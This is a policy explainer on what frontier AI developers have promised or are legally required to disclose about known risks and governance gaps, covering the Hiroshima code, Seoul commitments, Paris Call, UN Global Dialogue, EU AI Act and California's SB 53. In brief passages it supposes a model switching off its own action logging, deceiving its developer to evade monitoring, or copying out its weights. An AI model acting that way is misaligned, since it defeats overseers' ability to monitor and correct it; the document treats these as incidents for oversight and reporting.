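# What AI developers should have to disclose about known risks and governance gaps in international forums

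## What is a duty to disclose, and in which forums would it apply?

A duty to disclose is an obligation to volunteer information to someone who has not asked for it. In many places, a person selling a house must tell the buyer about a leaking roof, whether or not the buyer asks. The duty requires more than honesty, because a seller who answers every question truthfully but doesn't mention the leak may still have broken it.

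In AI governance, the question is whether frontier developers should have a duty to disclose when they take part in international forums. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An international forum is a meeting or standing process where several governments discuss AI governance and companies take part. No such forum appears to impose a general duty to disclose. Companies have made voluntary promises in some forums, a few jurisdictions have passed domestic reporting laws, and various groups have proposed going further.

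### The argument from unequal information

A frontier developer learns things about its models that nobody else can, because its staff test a model before release, log what goes wrong once people use it, and forecast what the next model will be able to do. Outsiders see mostly what the company publishes: a model card, which describes a model and some of its test results, and a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a closed meeting of policy experts in July 2026 at which participants complained that they could see little of developers' internal risk work beyond those documents.

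In *Thematic discussion 3*, the safety session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the delegate of the Universal Postal Union cited a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that most states depend on systems they can neither inspect nor audit. A member of that panel added that few people test whether governance frameworks work, and that any testers come from the companies that build the systems.

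Companies base their own claim to a seat on the same gap in knowledge. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the UN that industry should participate "on equal footing with governments" because it has insight into how AI works in practice. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that one speaker wanted companies involved in shaping standards because, in her view, they often understand the scope of AI development better than governments do. But if a company is given a seat because of what it knows, it is hard to see why it alone should decide which parts of that knowledge to share. Requiring companies only to answer questions truthfully would not help much, because a delegate whose ministry has no testing staff will not know that a particular test took place.

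There are reasonable objections to a duty to disclose. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack is useful to anyone planning one. Companies also have trade secrets, and CCIA warned that forcing them to reveal source code deters investment and harms cybersecurity. This objection applies more to handing over code than to reporting danger, since a company can report that a model failed a safety test without releasing any software. I expect the longest-lasting objection to be that a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard.

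### Known risks and governance gaps

A known risk is a danger for which a company already has evidence, such as a test result, an incident or an internal assessment. Suppose a developer's staff find, before release, that a model can guide a novice through breaking into a hospital's network. The risk is known from the day they record the result, even if no attack ever happens. An unsupported worry that future models might do such things is not a known risk.

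A governance gap is a danger or activity that no rule, overseer or working safeguard covers, whether inside a company or in public rules. As an example, an adviser to the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates told the UN session that several organizations monitor AI incidents, but they work separately and voluntarily, and nobody has a legal duty to report to them. When a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere may not hear of it before the same failure happens in theirs. She slightly overstated the legal point, since California, for one, has a reporting law, but the gap she described does exist between countries.

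Latvia's delegate described a case that involved both a risk and a governance gap. The team gathering text for an open European language model had to remove millions of articles that came from a coordinated disinformation network. Anyone training on similar material faced the same risk, but there was no shared standard for recording where training data comes from and no channel for warning others.

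Not everyone uses the term "governance gap" this way. In its written consultation before the Dialogue, the UN asked how governance gaps were affecting the respondent's country, region or sector. CCIA cited diverging national regulations, requirements to keep data within a country's borders, mandates to disclose source code, and copyright rules on training data. Most of these are existing rules that the association considers costly, so its answer is closer to lobbying than to disclosure. However, the UN had not asked respondents which dangers they knew about.

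### Where a duty could come from, and who would receive the information

A duty to disclose could have four sources, which differ mainly in what happens to a company that stays silent.

- Law. A legislature obliges the company to report and an authority can punish it if it does not. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, has public reporting provisions that cover four categories of risk, as Tanner and colleagues note. Such a law can be strict, but it creates a duty to report as the state directs, which need not include telling a meeting in Geneva anything.
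- A condition of participation, meaning something a company must do to enter a forum or to stay in it. The penalty is exclusion, which matters only to a company that wants to be there.
- A voluntary promise. The company chooses the wording and can usually withdraw it, at some cost to its reputation.
- Professional ethics. This binds people and not firms: many engineering codes expect members to warn of danger to the public even when an employer would prefer silence. AI research has no licensing body that could strike anyone off for failing to do so.

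The recipient of a disclosure matters as much as its source. A company might tell the public, the forum, a government in confidence, or other companies. In the case of the model that can guide a novice into a hospital's network, a government security agency could use the full technical record, and rival developers would want to know which kind of test exposed the problem. Publishing either in detail could do harm, but announcing only that the model failed would be safe and useful to other governments. The experts at the July meeting similarly suggested separating what companies should publish from what they should give to institutions and evaluators.

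Information disclosed to a forum can become public. The UN streamed the Dialogue on its web television service, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, and it posts the written submissions online. A duty to disclose to such a forum could cover only information fit for publication, unless the forum also set up a confidential channel.

### What companies do in summits, reporting schemes and closed meetings

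At leaders' summits, companies send their most senior people to talk to heads of government. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, where they joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented and list incident sharing among the summit's AI topics. They also describe a standing body that gives companies similar access, the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva on July 8. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so a company could take full part in its work without discussing the dangers of its own models.

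The G7's Hiroshima process comes closer to regular disclosure. Under its voluntary code of conduct, developers assess and reduce risks and disclose how they manage them, using a reporting framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. France's delegate told the UN session that 56 companies had signed up to the process's principles. The OECD (2026) recommended the process to the UN, together with its guidance on how companies can set up internal systems for finding and responding to risks. CCIA also praised the process for avoiding "more prescriptive or burdensome reporting requirements". However, a company can fully describe its risk management without naming a specific danger it has found. Political backing has also been uneven. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at Évian a month later omitted the process.

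Government testing institutes have more direct access to the evidence, because companies let them examine models. Members of the institutes' international network, which Britain chairs, compare testing methods, while the companies deal with individual governments. In May 2026 the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had signed earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A presidential order of June 2026 added a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and that its connection to the institute's work is unclear. Under both arrangements, the information goes to one government, and a country with no such agreement learns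 only what that government or the company decides to share.

Closed expert dialogues encourage candor but make it harder to hold companies accountable. Many follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Athens Roundtable of 2025 spent its afternoon in closed sessions on red lines for AI and on preparing for serious incidents, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that people from industry joined similar discussions in Geneva just after the UN Dialogue. An employee may well admit more in a closed session than in public, but nobody can cite the admission against the company afterwards, and governments outside the room may never learn of it.

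### How companies enter the UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest of these forums. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organizations other than governments. The second will be in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Governments do not negotiate at the Dialogue. Each session ends with a summary that the two co-chairs write on their own authority.

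A company can take part by sending a written submission, attending, and asking for a speaking slot. The United Nations' *Co-chairs' letter* (2026) directed stakeholders to an online form to request a slot. In the safety session, panelists from Infosys and elsewhere had three minutes each, and the organizers' system cut the microphone of any floor speaker who ran over. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also addressed the Dialogue. In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS on the absence of "some major frontier developers". A duty to disclose that applied only to participants would not cover those developers.

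To register, a company's representative had to upload a passport or identity card and a signed nomination letter on official letterhead, which the organizers then reviewed. The United Nations listed no other document for the private sector and barred anyone not representing an organization. Neither document concerns the risks a company knows of or its interests in the outcome. When the United Nations (2026) invited stakeholders that May, it likewise asked only for their "perspectives, expertise and practical experiences". The complaints about access in the safety session concerned other problems. For example, one speaker was standing in for a colleague who could not get a visa in time.

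The UN General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also set up a 40-member scientific panel. It requires every candidate for the panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, with updates after appointment, and provides for the publication of donations. It sets no comparable condition for companies in the Dialogue, which is open to "all relevant stakeholders".

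The consultation record suggests some support for more disclosure. The UN received 1,532 written submissions, with the largest share from civil society. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that most groups of respondents ranked safety first among the Dialogue's themes. Governments, which alone can change the Dialogue's terms, were the exception and put capacity-building first. None of the eleven questions that CCIA answered asked respondents to name dangers they had evidence of. Some respondents raised reporting anyway. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, for example, called for countries to converge on incident reporting and on companies' obligations.

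After the session, five civil society coalitions asked for "mechanisms for reporting identified risks" as part of rules on manipulative design, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) want the Dialogue to set expectations for frontier companies, including mandatory disclosures, though they accept that it has no legal authority to enforce them. They may have a chance to pursue this at the New York session, where the co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, taking contributions from others into account. What companies choose to disclose by then could affect which risks are included in those priorities.

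### Who decides which risks get measured

Costa Rica's co-chair of the safety session raised a problem that a duty to disclose would not solve by itself. She said the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. She argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," because the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they test in.

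She gave no case of a danger that went unmeasured for this reason, and the shares of computing power alone do not prove that one exists. Her point about language comes closest. She said that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, and that training and testing cover only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A developer that has never tested its model in a Creole language has no evidence that the model is dangerous in it, and so has no known risk to report. It does have a governance gap, because no one has checked the safeguards for those users. A duty that covered gaps as well as known risks would require the company to list what it had not tested, and would reduce its incentive to avoid testing.

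## What have AI companies promised to disclose in international forums?

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed several international texts that include promises to share information about their models. These promises are all voluntary, and they differ in what a company should share, who gets to see it, and how much the company may withhold. The most direct promise about known risks, also the newest, is in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, in which developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks."

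### The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. Three of its eleven actions deal directly with disclosure. Under the code, companies should publish a transparency report for each significant new release, covering the system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They should publish their governance and risk management policies. They should also "work towards" sharing information about incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.

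The code covers a lot of what a company would know about danger. The transparency reports should include the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to learn how it fails. The information to be shared includes evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities that the developer did not intend, and attempts by others to get around safeguards. But companies need to share that information only "as appropriate," and the G7 named no body to receive it. Companies also promise only to "work towards" sharing, so one that joins a working group on incidents and never reports any hasn't clearly broken its promise.

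The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online without checking them against company records. The framework is weaker than the code because most of its questions are about methods. The G7 wanted companies to publish what their red teams found, but a company can complete the questionnaire without reporting those findings, as long as it explains how its red teams work.

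The framework was updated in May 2026 and is still in use. Although the G7 leaders passed over the Hiroshima process at Évian, the signatories of the Paris Call named the process in November as one of the efforts they were building on. Reporting remains voluntary, but the framework gives developers from different countries a standing way to report to an international organization.

### The Seoul commitments

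Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain co-hosted. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define when a severe risk became intolerable and set out what the company would do if a model reached that point. A company that could not bring the risk back below that point would not develop or deploy the model.

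The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, with two exceptions. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, and they could withhold sensitive commercial information, but only if the harm from releasing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The weakness is that each company judges for itself whether an exception applies, and outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

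Under the Seoul commitments, companies should still share the details they withhold from the public with "trusted actors," including their home governments, as appropriate. Companies have promised most countries at an international forum only what the public gets. If the developer whose model can guide a novice into a hospital's network is American, it might publish a general statement and give the US government the technical record. Latvia, whose hospitals may run the same software, would get only the general statement unless the US government or the company chose to share more.

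The promise of openness was also about the framework and how the company was following it. A company can honestly report that a model stayed below its thresholds without describing the dangerous things the model did.

The Seoul commitments set a February 2025 deadline for publishing frameworks and no later deadline. Many signatories published theirs by then or afterward, and researchers have since graded the results. Laws in California and the European Union have made parts of the commitments compulsory for some developers. The Paris Call's signatories also described the Seoul commitments as groundwork.

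### New commitments in New Delhi

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew official delegations from more than 80 countries. Companies there voluntarily committed to share anonymized, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also committed to do more to test models in different languages and cultural settings.

The promise to test in more languages addresses part of the complaint that Costa Rica's co-chair would make in Geneva that July, because a company that does so will learn about more failures. But a company could keep the promise without telling another government what it found. Usage data would be more useful to a labor ministry than to a security agency.

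The governments' own declaration had seven pillars, which they called chakras, on subjects such as wider access to AI resources. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank that works on preventing major risks from AI, criticized the declaration in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The signatories of the Paris Call did not include New Delhi or the UN Global Dialogue, which had met four months earlier, among the efforts they were building on.

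### What developers promised in Paris

On the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that around 50 people joined by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft. Governments and companies signed the same text, which has separate passages for policymakers and for "developers of frontier models."

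The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The promise to disclose known risks has no qualifier, but in the same sentence developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." A company that has never let outside evaluators examine its models could argue that keeping them out is consistent with its existing practice.

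A company's lawyers might argue that those closing words also cover disclosure, since they come at the end of the whole sentence. That reading would be strained, because the first qualifier comes after the promise to disclose and clearly introduces the promise about evaluators, and "existing practices and arrangements" most plausibly refers to testing agreements.

Taken literally, the Paris promise is stronger than anything in the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments, because it explicitly covers known risks and makes no exception for trade secrets or for details that would help an attacker. No developer can have meant to promise that much. The company with the hospital model, for example, won't publish the steps of the attack, and it shouldn't. In practice each company will make its own exception, with no agreed limits, because the signatories didn't write one down. The Seoul companies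 at least accepted that they had to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society.

The sentence also leaves out most of what a government would need to know in order to rely on it:

- It names no recipient. A company could argue that the model card on its website is enough, or that it has told its home government.
- There is no deadline, so a company that reports a danger a year after finding it has arguably still disclosed it.
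- Nothing indicates how much detail is enough. "The model may assist with cyberattacks" and a summary of the test that showed it are both disclosures.
- It is unclear whether the promise covers models that a company uses only internally. In the very next sentence, developers promise to have ways of shutting models down "including during training and internal use." The drafters evidently had unreleased models in mind there, and they did not repeat the phrase for disclosure.

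The signatories want a common framework for evaluating models that focuses on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that become more autonomous or escape human control. A company might take "known risks" to mean only these. The disinformation that Latvia's delegate found in training data would then fall outside the promise, or at best be a borderline case.

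All the signatories, companies included, also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository, which "could" hold testing methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. The publishing commitment is more practical than the promise about known risks, because a standard format would make it easier to notice when a company had left something out. But the signatories do not define "sensitive," and a company would be tempted to apply that label to a finding that its model is dangerous.

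They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognized, under those authorities' oversight. This could be demanding in a country with detailed standards, but it requires nothing of companies where the government has no standards.

### Incidents and early warnings

The wording is softer on incidents. Policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems," and they call rapid alert systems essential, but in the paragraph on what they would share, they only "recognize the value" of sharing it.

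They recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents." They also see value in sharing "other material precursor signals of serious harm," meaning significant evidence, before anything serious happens, that it could. The information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies. They do not call for a new mechanism to carry it, but see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help."

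Including precursor signals improves on a scheme that covers events only after they cause harm. Suppose that during an internal test, a model switches off the software that records its actions, and staff notice and restore it within minutes. Nobody outside the company is affected, so the event might never be reported under an ordinary incident system. Other developers would still want to know about it, particularly if they use similar software.

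The incident in this example is also evidence of a danger, which makes it a known risk. If developers must disclose known risks without qualification, the company has already promised to report what it saw, even though the paragraph on incidents is weaker. A company could answer that "known risks" means general statements about a model, like those in a model card, and that individual events belong under incident sharing, where it made no firm promise. Both readings fit the words. Under the second, the unqualified promise would add little to current practice, and a cautious legal department would probably choose that reading.

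In a firmer promise, governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds and without fear of retaliation. A government might therefore learn of a test result from an employee even if the company kept it to itself. Developers did not make a matching promise not to retaliate against these employees, but they recognized the importance of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers.

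### Who signed, and who did not

The official pages list different signatories because the text stayed open after the meeting. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 9, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organizations, and states that the declaration is open to new endorsements. Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, published the same list the next day.

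The latest list, the Dutch government's of November 10, has nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, is missing without explanation, as are the civil society groups.

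Japan's position is uncertain. On November 11, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for more cooperation on AI safety but had not signed. The Dutch foreign ministry's list is better evidence because the Dutch government signed, and because press reports were still using the six-country version after the ministry had published its own. However, the ministry could still correct its list.

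The missing signatories matter more than these discrepancies. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the meeting. Amazon, xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing from the Dutch list. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments are on it: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Germany, Italy, India and South Korea are absent too, although one German company and one Italian company signed.

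Some of the companies that did sign may have promised very little about known risks. The promise applies to developers of frontier models, a term the signatories left undefined. Synthesia makes AI-generated video, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting models others have built. Either could reasonably say that the promise doesn't apply to it.

### Whether the Paris Call has any force

In a post about the meeting, which Stanciuc reproduces, Macron wrote that France had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. One was to better evaluate the risks of the most advanced models in an "independent and public" way. Under the more cautious text he was describing, developers support independent evaluation where appropriate, and the signatories publish the findings that are not sensitive.

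Stanciuc reports that CeSIA argued the declaration lacks enforcement power. The text supports this criticism. It sets no common limit on the risk a model may pose, no date by which a developer must disclose anything and no penalty for failing to disclose. It also doesn't assign any organization to collect the disclosures or identify missing ones.

In the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification." The Dutch version has the same list, but the Canadian version leaves out "verification." The difference has little practical effect, because no version provides a way to verify what a company discloses.

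The declaration can still be useful to others without penalties, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would probably not have accepted at a one-day meeting. A delegate at the UN Dialogue in New York next May could read the sentence on known risks aloud and ask OpenAI what it has disclosed under it, and to whom. The company would have to answer or decline in front of other governments. This only works with companies that signed the declaration and attend the meeting.

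### The promises side by side

The Paris Call has three rows in this table because its promises on known risks, evaluation findings and incidents differ widely in strength.

| Promise | What companies disclose | To whom | When | Exceptions | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, test results and governance policies; some incident information | The public; for incidents, also other developers, governments, civil society and academics | At each significant release; no date for incidents | Incident information only "as appropriate" | No penalty |
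| OECD reporting framework (2025, updated 2026) | Answers to questions about risk management | The OECD, which publishes them | On joining, with periodic updates | The company decides how much detail to give | No penalty, though anyone can see which companies have not reported |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework and how the company is following it | The public; home governments and other trusted actors for further detail | Framework by February 2025; no later date | Information that would increase risk; commercial secrets, if the harm of release is disproportionate | No penalty |
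| Paris Call (2026), known risks | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Not stated | Not stated | None stated | No penalty |
| Paris Call, evaluation findings | Findings in a standard format | The public | Not stated | "Sensitive" findings | No penalty |
| Paris Call, incidents | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and precursor signals | Governments and other companies | "Timely" | Signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing | No penalty, and no firm promise to break |

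A government that wanted to hold a company to its promises would do best to combine all three. The Paris Call has the broadest statement of what a company should disclose, the Seoul commitments have the most careful exception for withholding information, and the OECD already runs a place to publish the disclosures. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in all three, but the Paris Call doesn't commit them to report known risks through the OECD or to apply the Seoul exception when they withhold something.

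### Governance gaps are almost absent

None of these texts contains a promise to report governance gaps. Under the Hiroshima code, companies publish the policies they have, so readers must infer the gaps from what those policies leave out.

The Seoul commitments come closest to a promise to disclose governance gaps. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public are involved in assessing their models' risks and in checking that they follow their own frameworks. A company that lets nobody outside check its work would have to disclose that gap, but the promise covers no other kind.

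The Paris Call acknowledges several gaps but does not ask any company to identify its own. Policymakers recognize a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, which suggests that the law is currently unclear. Developers "acknowledge the risk" from people who remove safeguards from models, including by abliteration, a technique that edits an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, but they do not promise to report which of their own safeguards can be removed this way. Developers are also "committed to working on" a governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, but a company that has no independent oversight today can sign this commitment without disclosing that.

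The promise to disclose "limitations" might cover slightly more. A developer that knows its model's safeguards work badly in a Creole language has promised to disclose that weakness, because it is a limitation. But a developer that has never tested the safeguards in that language need not say anything, and a government whose citizens speak it cannot tell whether the developer tested and found no problem or never tested at all.

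## What does the law already make them report, and to whom?

Unlike most voluntary promises, the laws that bind frontier developers specify who receives each report, and most set a deadline and a penalty. As of early December 2026, the most detailed laws in force are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. South Korea and China also have reporting duties, Australia is planning some, and securities law separately requires companies to disclose risks to investors.

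None of the laws discussed here requires companies to report to an international forum, but foreign governments can still get some of the information. An American developer that sells its model in Europe must report to the EU, and some of the laws require companies to publish what they know.

### The European Union's AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," meaning large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

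Under Article 55, a developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Since testing is compulsory, a developer cannot lawfully avoid learning about a danger by declining to test. This partly answers the objection that a duty to report discourages developers from looking for problems, although they still have some say in how thoroughly they test.

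Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. It turns the Act's general duties into specific reports and deadlines. Companies sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice*, Zacherl's (2025) unofficial online edition, reproduces the drafters' warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

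A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees and receives an interim version. In the report, the company justifies its view that the model's risks are acceptable and describes the limits of its safeguards. The company also includes any available reports by outside evaluators and, if it used none for its model evaluations, explains why. This is one of the few requirements in any of these regimes that makes a company disclose a governance gap. The company must also outline how its models may change over the next six months.

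Every signatory must assess four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category explicitly includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people to carry out, so a developer whose model can guide a novice into a hospital's network would almost certainly have to report that finding.

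The AI Office does not learn everything. A company may redact the model report if a national security law requires it, so the US government could in principle restrict what an American developer tells the office. The report is due when a model goes on the market, so a company may never submit one for a model that only its own staff use. The public learns even less, because companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

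The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms, such as a death or serious damage to property. Samwald and colleagues gave each type of harm its own deadline for a first report, and included cybersecurity breaches:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the model copies them out itself.
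- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

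A near miss does not by itself trigger an incident report. If a model briefly switched off its own logging, for example, the company might have to revise its model report, but it would have no deadline measured in days. The Paris Call's non-binding language on "precursor signals" is broader in this respect.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

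Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. The Commission and member states may, where necessary, share confidential information with regulators in a country outside the EU if they have an arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This sharing is optional, and the provision covers regulators in individual countries, not a meeting of many governments.

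Latvia is better placed than most countries because it belongs to the EU. A company may have to send its incident reports to Latvian authorities as well as to the AI Office. Those authorities can also ask the AI Office to obtain a model's technical documentation when they strictly need it for their own supervision (Zacherl), which countries outside the EU have no right to do.

### California's SB 53

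The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind.

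In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment. When the California developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The Seoul commitments have no comparable rule for redactions.

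The main weakness is the definition of catastrophic risk. The danger must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
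- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition might not cover the model that can break into a hospital. It includes expert-level help with a weapon, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A company could argue that a novice who follows the model's instructions step by step is supervising the attack. The company would then not have to report the finding, even if an attack could kill more than 50 patients.

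In the transparency report, developers must list the languages a model supports, but they do not have to say which of those languages they tested its safeguards in.

SB 53 requires more than the European Code does for models that companies use only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and only staff who need the information may see them.

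All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The legislature did not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, so it is unclear whether the 15 days begin when an engineer notices a problem or when a manager confirms it.

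Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: a catastrophe as the law defines it, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. A company therefore wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident if nobody was killed or injured. Under the European Code, it would have to report the theft within five days.

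The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the behavior must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The incident rule therefore doesn't cover many of the early warnings that other developers would find most useful, because they come from such tests.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

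California can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. The sharing provision does not cover the internal-use summaries. A foreign government will probably see only an annual overview of anonymized, aggregated information. The first overview is due on January 1, 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's index of agency reports.

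The whistleblower rules also limit who can receive a protected report. They cover employees whose job involves addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has broken the law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these rules would not protect an employee who took the same evidence to a delegate at the UN Dialogue.

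### California's rule against misleading statements

One part of SB 53 could matter in international forums, though the law does not mention them. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban is not limited to documents filed in California, so on a plain reading it also covers a speech in Geneva. A company might contest the state's power to penalize what it says abroad.

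An executive who never mentioned catastrophic risk would not break this rule, so it does not create a duty to disclose. But an executive who told delegates that a model had passed its safety tests, and left out a serious failure in one of them, would have told a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but misleads by omission. The company could defend a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

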